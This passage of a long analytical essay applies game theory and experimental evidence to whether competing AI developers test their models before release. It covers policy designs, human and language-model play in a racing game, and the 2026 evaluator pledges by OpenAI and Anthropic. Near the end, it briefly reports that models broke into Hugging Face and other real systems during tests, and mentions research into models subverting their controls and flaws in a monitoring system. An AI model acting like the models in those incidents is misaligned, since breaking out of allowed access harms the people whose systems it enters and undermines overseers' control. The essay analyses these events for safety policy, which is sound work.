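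The other design can work even if only one country adopts it, because it reduces how much the domestic developer can take from a foreign rival by releasing early. Suppose the tax exempts testing and lowers that amount to 4, while the foreign developer can still take 10. If the foreign developer tests alone, it now gives up 20 in total and gains 21. It therefore tests regardless of what the domestic developer does, and the domestic developer does better by testing too.

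That result does not hold if the foreign developer never tests, perhaps because its government wants it to win whatever the risk. The domestic developer would then lose 10 to the foreign developer's early release, and the tax at home would not reduce this loss. The domestic developer would need to be paid more than 5 to make testing worthwhile.

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel make a broader case for payments in *Racing to Safety*. They argue that policymakers reject conventional safety regulation because it would burden only American firms. They propose instead a tax credit for safety research and incentives for consumers to buy secure AI products. The government would also recover tax benefits from developers whose systems prove unsafe, and spend the money on public safety programmes. They think this can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable.

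Another possibility is a charge that labs choose to pay. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes an intermediary that arranges for labs to share compute and data and charges a fee on each deal. The fee is Pigouvian, meaning that it makes labs pay for harm they impose on others. The money collected would cover the extra risk of catastrophe from the faster progress that sharing allows. Labs would pay because sharing was worth more to them than the fee, and a lab that went around the intermediary would lose access to later deals. The argument assumes that direct deals between labs are expensive to arrange and police. If they became cheap, labs would have less reason to pay the fee.

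### When nobody knows the threshold

Officials would have to set a tax without knowing how dangerous untested systems are or how developers value their stakes. The table shows what happens when the chance that an untested release ends in disaster isn't 30%, under the tax that exempts testing and cuts the head start to 4.

| Chance of disaster | Value of testing if rival skips | Value of testing if rival tests | Outcome at a full cost of 20 |
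|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 12.75 | 15 | Both skip |
| 25% | 18.75 | 25 | Both test or both skip |
| 30% | 21 | 30 | Both test |
| 60% | 24 | 60 | Both test |
| 80% | 16 | 80 | Both test or both skip |

The tax removes the low-testing equilibrium only if the chance of disaster is between about 28% and 72%. Below that range, a developer that tests alone gains too little protection to justify the expense. Above it, the rival's untested system will probably ruin that developer anyway.

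A government wouldn't need to know in advance how high to set the tax. It could start low and raise the rate until developers began running tests. As with a gradual subsidy, it might see no change for a long time and give up just before reaching the rate that would make them switch. Once both developers were testing, it could lower the tax again and testing could continue.

The same trial and error is dangerous with a tax on all compute. If developers are already testing, officials may see no harm at 20% or 30%. Above 40%, testing collapses, and lowering the tax back to 30% doesn't restore it.

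### A mandate, liability or a subsidy to one developer

In the worked example, a developer that tests alone is 5 worse off than one that skips testing. Other policies can close this gap without relying on an uncertain link between the price of compute and the head start.

| Policy | What removes the low-testing equilibrium | Cost to the government if it works |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate with a fine | An expected fine above 5 for skipping | Inspections |
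| Liability | Expected damages above 5 for skipping | Courts |
| Subsidy to one developer | A payment above 5 for testing | The payment and inspections |
| Tax that exempts testing | A head start below 5 | Inspections, offset by revenue |

The fine must be larger if inspectors miss some violations, and must exceed 10 if they catch only half of the developers that skip testing. Even a fine too small to rule out skipping helps, because an expected penalty of 3 leaves both equilibria in place but lowers the confidence a developer needs that its rival will test from 56% to 22%. If the mandate binds only one of the two developers, the other will still test, because it does better by testing when its rival does.

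King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes a package Senator Warner proposed in July 2026 as including the first federal mandate for pre-release access to the most advanced models. Closing the gap in the example would also require a penalty or a release delay for developers who skipped the tests.

Liability works poorly for the disaster itself, because a developer ruined by it can't pay damages. The law could instead require insurance before release. If every developer had to carry 20 of insurance for harm to outsiders, and insurers charged 30% of that for an untested system and nothing for a tested one, skipping the tests would cost an extra 6. Insurers would then need to judge how good the tests were.

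Liability for smaller accidents could have the same effect. Suppose an untested system also has a one in four chance of causing ordinary harm that costs its developer 24 in damages. That adds 6 to the expected cost of skipping tests, so both developers test. This protects people from the catastrophe only if the same tests catch both kinds of danger. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the lawsuits by running cheap reliability checks that don't reduce the risk of catastrophe.

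A subsidy is cheapest when the government gives it to one pivotal developer, whose choice changes what the others do. If one developer receives slightly more than 5 for testing, it tests whatever its rival does, and the rival then gains 4 by testing without a subsidy. Paying both would cost twice as much and achieve nothing more. The payment is small compared with the 35 that each developer gains when both test instead of skipping.

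Paying one developer to test works only if its rival knows about the payment and would then test too. Suppose the two developers have full costs of 24 and 29. A payment of just over 3 to the first is enough to get both to test, because the second gains 1 by testing when the first does. If the second developer's full cost is 31, it will skip testing however much the first receives, unless the government also pays the second more than 1.

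With five developers, the government has to persuade four of them in turn. The first will test only if it receives more than 18.8, since all four others might skip. The second can count on the first to test, so it needs only 15.7. The third needs 11.3, the fourth needs 5, and the fifth tests without payment. The payments total about 51, compared with a combined gain of 336 if all five test instead of none. But the first developer receives more than its tests cost, to make up for the customers it might lose, and rivals may well object to this.

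### When a weak rule lowers safety

Weak safety rules can be worse than none if they apply to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it for one use, such as medical screening. The two share the revenue. If the law sets a minimum level of safety only for the specialist, the developer can cut its own safety work because the specialist must still bring the product up to the minimum.

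A numerical example based on a simple version of their model shows how regulation can lower safety. Suppose each unit of safety in the finished product earns each company 1, and each company's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, so the product reaches a safety level of 1 and each company makes 0.75. Now suppose the law requires the specialist's product to reach 0.8. The developer can add nothing and leave the specialist to add the full 0.8. Safety falls to 0.8, while the developer's profit rises from 0.75 to 0.8. The specialist makes only 0.16 but still prefers that to leaving the market.

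Rules for both companies can make both better off. If the developer has to add at least 0.55 units of safety and the finished product has to reach 1.1, each company adds 0.55 and makes about 0.80. Neither would do this alone, because each pays the whole cost of its extra safety work but shares the revenue. The rules allow each company to rely on the other's effort, which is why Laufer and colleagues call regulation a commitment device.

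The model's results are a reason not to place the whole duty to test on the hospitals and banks that use AI. Because the model describes a supply chain, it doesn't show that weak rules would make competing developers less safe. Among competing developers, the more likely failure is that a rule has no effect, as would happen if a mandate accepted the superficial tests that both developers chose in the earlier case.

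### Paying inspectors who find nothing

Most of these policies depend on inspectors, who may also lack a reason to do their work well. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies a market in which governments require AI companies to hire private regulators. A regulator can spend money on good methods for detecting unsafe development or save the money and detect nothing. Companies see which kind of regulator they have before deciding how safely to work.

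In the model, better detection changes the equilibria much as a tax does. It lowers the payoff from being unsafe, because a company that is caught has to slow down. If the regulator is good enough at detecting unsafe companies, the only equilibrium can shift from being unsafe to being safe.

Bova and colleagues find that "bounty incentives", which encourage good regulators by paying them for each unsafe company they catch, undermine the market. Companies that face a good regulator behave safely, so it catches nobody and earns no bounties to cover its higher costs. Regulators then stop investing in detection, and companies behave unsafely again.

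Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives" instead. The government pays every regulator except those that missed unsafe behaviour they should have found. Suppose that, for each company a regulator oversees, good detection costs it 1 and the government pays it 3. With a bounty, a good regulator whose companies all behave safely loses 1 per company, while a poor one breaks even. With vigilant incentives, the good regulator makes 2 per company. A poor regulator whose companies are unsafe makes 3 if the government doesn't discover the failure and nothing if it does. Good detection is therefore the better choice if the government discovers more than a third of these failures.

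Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the government still needs enough expertise to check the regulators. When the danger is low, generous payments also lead more regulators to invest in detection, which slows down companies whose speed would have done little harm. Bova and colleagues find that private regulators handle this trade-off under uncertainty much better than direct government regulation does, and they recommend larger payments only where an accident would do great harm to people outside the industry.

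## What do people and AI models do when they play such games?

The worked example assumes that each developer works out and makes the choice with the highest payoff. People who play similar games for money often choose differently, and so do language models.

### A race between two players

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, and 340 finished. Each played as a company racing against one rival. In every round, both players chose simultaneously between safe and unsafe development. A safe move took a player 1 step forward, while an unsafe move took them 1.5 steps forward and earned more that round.

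| Player's earnings in a round | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player plays unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so the average length was nine. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who were level split the prize. But the winner could suffer a setback that wiped out the prize and all other earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who lost couldn't suffer a setback.

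If players must choose to be either safe or unsafe for the whole game, it has the two equilibria described earlier only when the maximum risk is in a middle range.

| Maximum risk | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 51.5% | Both unsafe |
| 51.5% to 92.1% | Both safe or both unsafe |
| Above 92.1% | Both safe |

The 60% and 90% groups both played in the middle range, but near opposite ends of it. If players had to choose once for the whole race, those in the 60% group would need to be 68% confident that their rival would play safe before choosing safety themselves, as calculated earlier. For the 90% group, the same calculation gives a threshold of only 3%.

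Players can also react to each other, which undermines a strategy of always playing safe. A player who makes one unsafe move and then only safe ones finishes half a step ahead of a rival who always plays safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that player has only a 10% chance of a setback and expects about 99 points, instead of 59 from always playing safe. Domingos and Han add two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one starting with a safe move and the other with an unsafe one. Always playing safe is then not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. At 10% and 60%, both players are unsafe throughout in every equilibrium. At 90%, both start with a safe move and copy each other, so neither ever makes an unsafe move.

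### What the players did

People's behaviour changed much less than the theory predicts. After the first round, 64% of moves were unsafe in the 10% group, compared with 56% in both the 60% and 90% groups. Domingos and Han had planned in advance to compare the 60% and 90% groups, and found no difference. Someone in the 90% group who played unsafe at the average rate and won had about an even chance of losing everything.

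The 10% group did play unsafe more often than the others, but this comparison is less reliable. Domingos and Han added the group after seeing how the first players behaved, and 69% of its members came from South Africa, against 23% of the 60% group. When they adjusted for nationality, age and other differences, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

People's taste for risk, which the experiment measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their moves either, but the rival's last move did. The odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had played unsafe, so a player with a 50% chance of playing unsafe after a rival's safe move would have a 70% chance after an unsafe one. This looks like the copying that a stag hunt would produce, although some pairs may have been more reckless than others from the start. For a player whose own last move was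 safe, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds by 1.9 in the main analysis. In another analysis, which allowed for each pair's typical level of unsafe play, the figure was 1.3 and fell just short of statistical significance.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, each further step behind was associated with about a third higher odds of an unsafe move. That result was only just significant, and was no longer significant when the analysis left out how the player had opened the race. After a player's own unsafe move, those who were ahead were slightly more inclined to play unsafe again. These patterns are hard to interpret partly because unsafe moves put players ahead, so the leaders include many of the players who take the most risks. Domingos and Han describe the results as exploratory and warn against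 interpreting them as causal.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports how seven language models played the race, with 60 players for each model. Most were small, cheap models, although the paper's subtitle calls them frontier models. The table gives the share of unsafe moves for the five models with published figures at each risk level. The first row comes from a simulation in which players gradually adopt strategies that earn more. The figures for people leave out the first round.

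| Players | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated players | 99.2% | 98.0% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

Of the other two models, Claude Opus 5 matched the simulation more closely than people did. It almost always played unsafe at 10% and almost never at 90%. Claude Sonnet 5 played unsafe in 22% of its first five moves.

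An AI model can play unsafe about as often as people do without choosing its moves in the same way. GPT-5.4-nano's average was almost the same as people's, but its rival's last move was of little use in predicting its next one. In a statistical model of the players' choices, the rival's last move carried 7% of the weight for GPT-5.4-nano and 48% for people. It carried 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, although Sonnet played unsafe far less often than people did.

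The models also varied much less from one race to the next than people did. When Pham and colleagues sorted the players' first five rounds into 11 common patterns, people showed all 11, while every Claude Opus 5 player fell into one of two. Running a model 60 times may be closer to asking one person 60 times than to asking 60 people. Changing one sentence of the prompt to describe the company's executive as keen on risk, instead of averse to it, raised the share of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

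Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano.

| Players in the race | Unsafe moves by GPT-5-nano | Unsafe moves by GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily less safe as the number of players grew. In the larger races, GPT-5.4-nano chose the unsafe option much more often than it had against a single rival, but those races also had different payoffs and longer prompts, so the extra competitors may not be the reason.

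In these larger races, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. GPT-5.4-nano's position made hardly any difference to how often it played unsafe. When the prompt told GPT-5-nano to favour risk, the pattern reversed, and it played unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that players took the lead by playing unsafe often, a problem that also makes the human results hard to interpret.

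It isn't clear that the seven models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension only on a different model, the older and smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. Retelling the same game as a different story changed that model's share of unsafe moves by up to 34 percentage points. Until the seven models pass such a test, their play is poor evidence of what people would do, let alone what companies would do.

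### The weakest link

Economists have much older evidence on games with a good and a bad equilibrium. The best-known experiment is in van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. It used a game like the Bryant model described earlier, in which the lowest effort anyone makes limits what the whole group produces. Each person chose an effort from 1 to 7 and earned

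$0.60 + $0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − $0.10 × (own effort).

Each person earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. If just one person chose 1, that person still earned $0.70, but anyone who had chosen 7 earned $0.10.

Group size made a large difference, according to Crawford (1991), *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*. In groups of 14 to 16, people began with widely different efforts, but by the tenth round 72% were choosing 1, the lowest. When the same people played in fixed pairs, 90% reached 7, the highest, within seven rounds.

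Large groups find this so hard because a player needs more confidence in each of the others as the group grows. Choosing 7 instead of 1 gains $0.60 if everyone else chooses 7 and loses $0.60 if anyone chooses 1, so it is worth doing only if there is at least a 50% chance that all the others will choose 7. A player with one partner therefore has to be 50% sure of that partner, while a player with 14 others who choose independently has to be 95% sure of each. The confidence needed rises in the same way in the worked example, from 56% with two developers to 88% with five.

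Keeping the same partner also helped the pairs. When people got a new partner every round, their efforts showed no clear trend. In a later stag hunt experiment by Clark and Sefton, 60% of players took the cooperative risk in the first round if they knew they would keep the same partner, but only 30% did if partners changed. They had no history to go on yet, so those with fixed partners were probably trying to set an example. A handful of AI companies that face each other year after year are more like the fixed pairs in this respect.

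### Talking first

*When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006), a survey of such experiments, reports Clark and Sefton's result and also covers communication. In a 1992 stag hunt, two players each got 1,000 if both took the risky option. A player who took it alone got nothing, and a player who took the secure option got 800 whatever the other did. Pairs often failed to reach the better outcome when neither player could send a message, and still failed fairly often when only one could. When both could, the failures disappeared.

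But those players had no reason to lie, because someone who planned to take the secure 800 gained nothing by persuading the other to take a risk. Clark, Kay and Sefton changed the payoffs so that a player who chose the secure option got 900 if the other took the risk and 700 otherwise. Their results supported Robert Aumann's objection to cheap talk. AI developers in the worked example also have a reason to lie, because one that skips testing still gains if it talks its rival into testing.

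Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failures are probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it, because people usually have several things that help them coordinate, such as communication and repeated contact. They also describe an experiment that is evidence against using risk dominance to predict what people will choose. Rankin, van Huyck and Battalio had groups of eight play 75 slightly different stag hunts in changing pairs. By the last ten rounds, about 90% of choices were cooperative, even in games where the secure option was risk dominant. The worked example narrowly favours skipping tests, but this result suggests that might matter less than the theory of selection implies.

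Their optimism doesn't carry over easily to a race, because in most of the experiments they review, nobody can get ahead by letting the others down. They also point out that researchers have done little to match the laboratory games to real situations, so counting successes and failures in the laboratory can't establish how common failure is elsewhere.

The survey also reports Weber's finding that a group could keep up high effort as it grew if it started small, grew slowly and told each new member about its record. The leading developers could likewise establish testing among themselves before other companies catch up. But the newcomers in Weber's experiment had the same payoffs as everyone else, and a start-up with little to lose might skip testing even if it knew and believed the others' record.

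### When the incentive ends

Van Huyck and colleagues also tried something close to a temporary subsidy. After the large groups had sunk to low effort, the experimenters made effort free. In the first round, 84% of people chose 7, the highest effort, and by the fifth round 96% did. The experimenters then restored the cost of effort. Although people had just seen almost everyone choose 7, within five rounds 84% were choosing 1.

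Brandts and Cooper (2006) found the opposite. They started with low rewards for coordinating, let groups settle into a poor outcome, and then raised the rewards. People put in more effort, and large increases in rewards worked no better than small ones. When the rewards were later reduced, people mostly kept up their effort.

This may be because of what players learned about each other. When effort is free, choosing high effort doesn't show what a player will do once it costs money again. When effort still costs money and only the reward for success has grown, players who choose high effort show that they are willing to rely on the others. If that is right, a tax or subsidy is more likely to have a lasting effect when developers still pay part of the cost of testing while it is in force. Paying for all of their tests would produce more testing at first but less trust once the payments stopped.

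### How large does a committed minority have to be?

A few people who refuse to go along with a bad convention can sometimes overturn it. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, had ten online groups of 20 to 30 people settle on a name for a face in a photograph. Members met in random pairs and earned money when they gave the same name. Once a group had agreed, the researchers added people instructed to always give the same alternative name. These minorities failed when they made up less than about a quarter of the group, but larger ones won over most of the other members.

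Getting all AI developers to test may take more than a committed quarter of them. In the naming game, either name is as good as the other and people need only match one partner at a time, whereas a developer in the worked example needs nearly all of its rivals to test. With five developers and a full cost of 26, four must be committed to testing before the fifth will join them, while one developer committed to skipping tests, a fifth of the group, is enough to end testing. If the full cost fell to 14, two committed testers would be enough to bring in the other three. The number of committed developers needed to sway the rest therefore depends on what testing costs, and a company that wants to lead by example could do more by making tests cheaper for everyone than by recruiting one more ally.

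### From players to companies

Players in the race experiment reacted to what their rival had just done, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to AI developers. Companies watch each other's releases closely, and an executive who sees a competitor rush may well want to rush too. But players in the experiment saw their rival's last move, earnings, progress and accumulated risk after every round. A developer often can't tell how well a rival has tested, so it may react to rumours, or to a release date that has nothing to do with skipped tests.

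Companies also decide differently from the players, who had two minutes for each move and were playing for a £2 prize. Unlike the players, a board can spend months on the decision and hire people to estimate the risk, which ought to make companies respond more to the size of the danger. It can also have lawyers turn a promise into a contract with penalties, which the players couldn't do and which could give others a reason to believe the promise. But each player's own money was at stake, whereas a company's managers may not bear the losses they impose on its owners.

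A longer race could make competitors either more or less willing to take risks. Most of the races in these games were over within about ten rounds, so a player who fell behind had little chance to recover except by taking risks. A company that expects to compete for decades can accept coming second with one model, unless it believes a small lead in AI will grow until nobody can catch up.

The largest difference is who suffers when something goes wrong. In the race experiment, the setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, and only if that player won or tied. If one player's setback instead wiped out both players' earnings, the boundaries would, by calculation, stay at 51.5% and 92.1%, because an unsafe rival's setback would reduce a player's payoffs from safe and unsafe play in the same proportion.

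Losing would no longer be safe if both players shared the setback. In the experiment, with a maximum risk of 90%, a player who opens safely and then copies an always-unsafe rival stays half a step behind and keeps about 17 points from a nine-round race. Being unsafe throughout would earn only about 7, so the player does better by letting the rival win and face the setback. If the setback were shared, the player who stayed behind would expect fewer than 2 points. A company in second place would then have a strong interest in whether the leader had tested its system, an interest the players in this experiment never had.

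## Do AI companies' testing decisions in fact depend on one another?

AI companies' policies make some safeguards depend on what rivals do. In September 2026, OpenAI publicly promised to match a pledge by Anthropic. It is much harder to show that one company's decision changed how much another tested, because the same accidents, laws and political pressure affected all of them.

### Policies that mention rivals

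Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff recommend whether a model is safe enough to release, and the company's leaders accept or reject their advice. The version updated on 15 April 2025 allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if "another frontier AI developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI promised to confirm first that the danger had really changed, to announce the adjustment, and to check that it didn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the rival's.

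Critics of the update singled out this clause, according to Fortune (2025). It allows OpenAI to lower its standards in response to a careless rival, but not all the way to the rival's level. If two companies both kept strictly to such a rule, neither could start a decline, because neither would go below the other, but a third company without the rule still could. The wording may change, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

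Anthropic used to promise to reduce its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever other developers did, although it had always warned that it might drop key commitments if others didn't keep similar ones. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has included an appendix of commitments related to competitors since version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, contains three such commitments.

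| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a "highly capable" model, when Anthropic has one or is about to | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all those with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", and delay until it can |
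| Strong evidence that one has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make "a significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's own research on AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. The first two promises therefore concern a later and more dangerous stage of AI than most releases so far have reached.

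The second promise is close to the stag hunt, because Anthropic will hold back if all its serious competitors do. One careless competitor releases Anthropic from the promise, just as one developer that always skips tests ends testing in the five-developer example. Anthropic does not promise to delay when rivals are close behind and at least one is careless, which is when the pressure to skip tests is greatest. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and it clarified in April that it remains free to do so (Anthropic, 2026).

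These conditions apply to delaying a model, not to testing it. Anthropic promises to publish a report on its models' risks, including test results, every three to six months, whatever its rivals do. It also promises, again regardless of rivals, to publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. In the worked example's terms, Anthropic will pay for the tests (c) unconditionally but will accept the loss of a head start (h) only under certain conditions. The conditional commitment matters more because a test protects people only if a bad result can stop a release.

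Anthropic's stated reason for the policy is competition. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. In a statement that Firstpost reported, it also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. But GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a second reason, unrelated to rivals. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level of ability would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it.

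A company that wanted looser rules for its own reasons could also blame its rivals. The clauses show that executives at both companies consider competitors' safeguards relevant, but not how often this has changed a decision.

### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. Dario Amodei had just made the same promise for Anthropic. Because Altman's pledge was an explicit response to Amodei's, it is better evidence that one company influenced the other than two similar announcements alone would be.

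Anthropic took its first step within a week, announcing in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and the consulting company Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. It acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. As Stanciuc points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic is itself paying Accenture, although it thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

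Anthropic took a more substantial step on 15 October, when it announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the non-profit evaluator. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, which works on biological threats, needs approval to publish.

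OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to take part. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Much of this work concerns training and internal use, so it isn't a test that a model has to pass before release. It could still catch harm that happens earlier, which Hobbhahn considers the greater danger.

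Researchers told NPR that this fell well short of what Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale says only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

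By the end of November, Anthropic had largely kept its promise with one evaluator, and OpenAI had partly kept its own. According to a Reuters report described by NDTV, both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets.

It is less clear that Anthropic's pledge caused OpenAI's programme. OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's pledge, and thinks the omission looks like a retreat from a stronger promise. Anthropic cited both its own pledge and the accord in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

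OpenAI had also tried the idea before either company made its pledge. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, each had a researcher inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI might therefore have expanded the pilot in the autumn even if Anthropic had promised nothing.

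### Who lets outsiders test before release?

OpenAI has let outsiders examine early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its account of external testing. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it listed the American and British AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs as partners. For o3, it gave outside assessors both early versions and the final release candidates. In 2026, Apollo compared GPT-5.6 Sol with pre-release versions of the model (Apollo Research, *Scheming research*). That August, OpenAI said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate the hacking abilities of its next model, Astra, before deployment (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

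Other leading developers have given outsiders similar access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their unedited reasoning. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* lists the participants as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically instead of tying it to releases.

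Four competitors opened their models to METR in the same period, but because METR ran the exercise with all four, the shared timing doesn't show that they copied one another. Each might have agreed whatever the others did, or only because it heard that the others would, and the list of participants can't distinguish these cases. A record of the order in which they agreed, and of what METR had told each about the others, would be much more informative.

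### Are tests getting shorter?

The public evidence on testing times is thin, but most of it suggests that outside testers get less time than they used to. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they now had days instead of weeks. METR had earlier complained that it got less time with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini than with o1, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. These are testers' recollections and complaints about particular models rather than consistent measurements.

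Competition and technology could each explain the change. In its 2025 update, OpenAI said that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that it had built automated tests to keep up. A company that releases more often may spend less time on each model without testing less overall. For example, testing four models a year for four weeks each takes 112 days, while testing 12 for ten days each takes 120.

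Anthropic once gave itself more time between tests for reasons unrelated to its rivals. In October 2024 it changed its policy to require a full round of tests at least every six months instead of every three, because the shorter interval had forced its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. It also admitted that it had finished its latest round three days late. An outsider who knew only that Anthropic was testing half as often might have mistaken the change for a response to competition.

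Testing can also slow suddenly after an accident. OpenAI temporarily slowed its testing after its models broke into Hugging Face, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. It also paused some work in which models could run code or reach the internet, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

### Causes that affect every company

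That accident is the most obvious reason several companies might have become more careful in the same few months of 2026. After OpenAI disclosed it, Anthropic said it had found that its own models had broken into real systems during tests. OpenAI's disclosure may well have prompted Anthropic to look. If so, OpenAI influenced Anthropic by revealing a danger, not by deciding to test more.

Such news can make independent decisions look interdependent. In the worked example, at a full cost of 20, each developer skips testing if it puts the chance of disaster at 15% and tests if it puts the chance at 30%, whatever its rival does. An accident that raised both developers' estimates from 15% to 30% would make them start testing at the same time, but each would have done so even if the other had not.

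Political pressure also affected the whole industry, and six companies signed the White House accord in September. In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI announced its embedded assessors at about the same time. A company under such pressure has good reason to invite outside inspectors even if no competitor does.

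Laws can bring companies' practices together more slowly. Besides the EU's code of practice, companies face a California law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and New York and Illinois have passed laws of their own. A company that sells in all these places may find it simplest to adopt one set of practices that satisfies them all. If its rivals do the same, their practices may become similar without any imitation.

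Companies' documents can partly show which changes the law caused. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework explains how it meets the Californian and European requirements, while its Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond them. Anthropic likewise addresses California's requirements in separate documents. If a company changes only its legal document, the law is the likely cause. A change to the voluntary document needs another explanation, but that could be an accident or public pressure rather than a competitor's decision.

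### The reflection problem

The economist Charles Manski analysed this difficulty, which he called the *reflection problem*, in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993). Someone who knows nothing about mirrors and sees a person and their reflection move together can't tell which is causing the other to move. Similarly, a researcher who sees that members of a group behave alike can't tell from this whether they influence one another.

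Manski distinguished three reasons for similar behaviour. In an *endogenous effect*, a developer tests more because its rivals test more. In a *contextual effect*, it responds to its rivals' characteristics rather than their behaviour. Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead is an example, because it depends on how capable competitors' models are, not on how well competitors test those models. In a *correlated effect*, developers behave alike because they are similar or face the same circumstances, such as an accident or a new law.

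Only endogenous effects can make both widespread testing and widespread skipping sustain themselves. They also create the multiplier that Cooper and John describe.

Some arithmetic shows why observing the industry as a whole doesn't separate these effects. Suppose a developer tests for

T = a + bR

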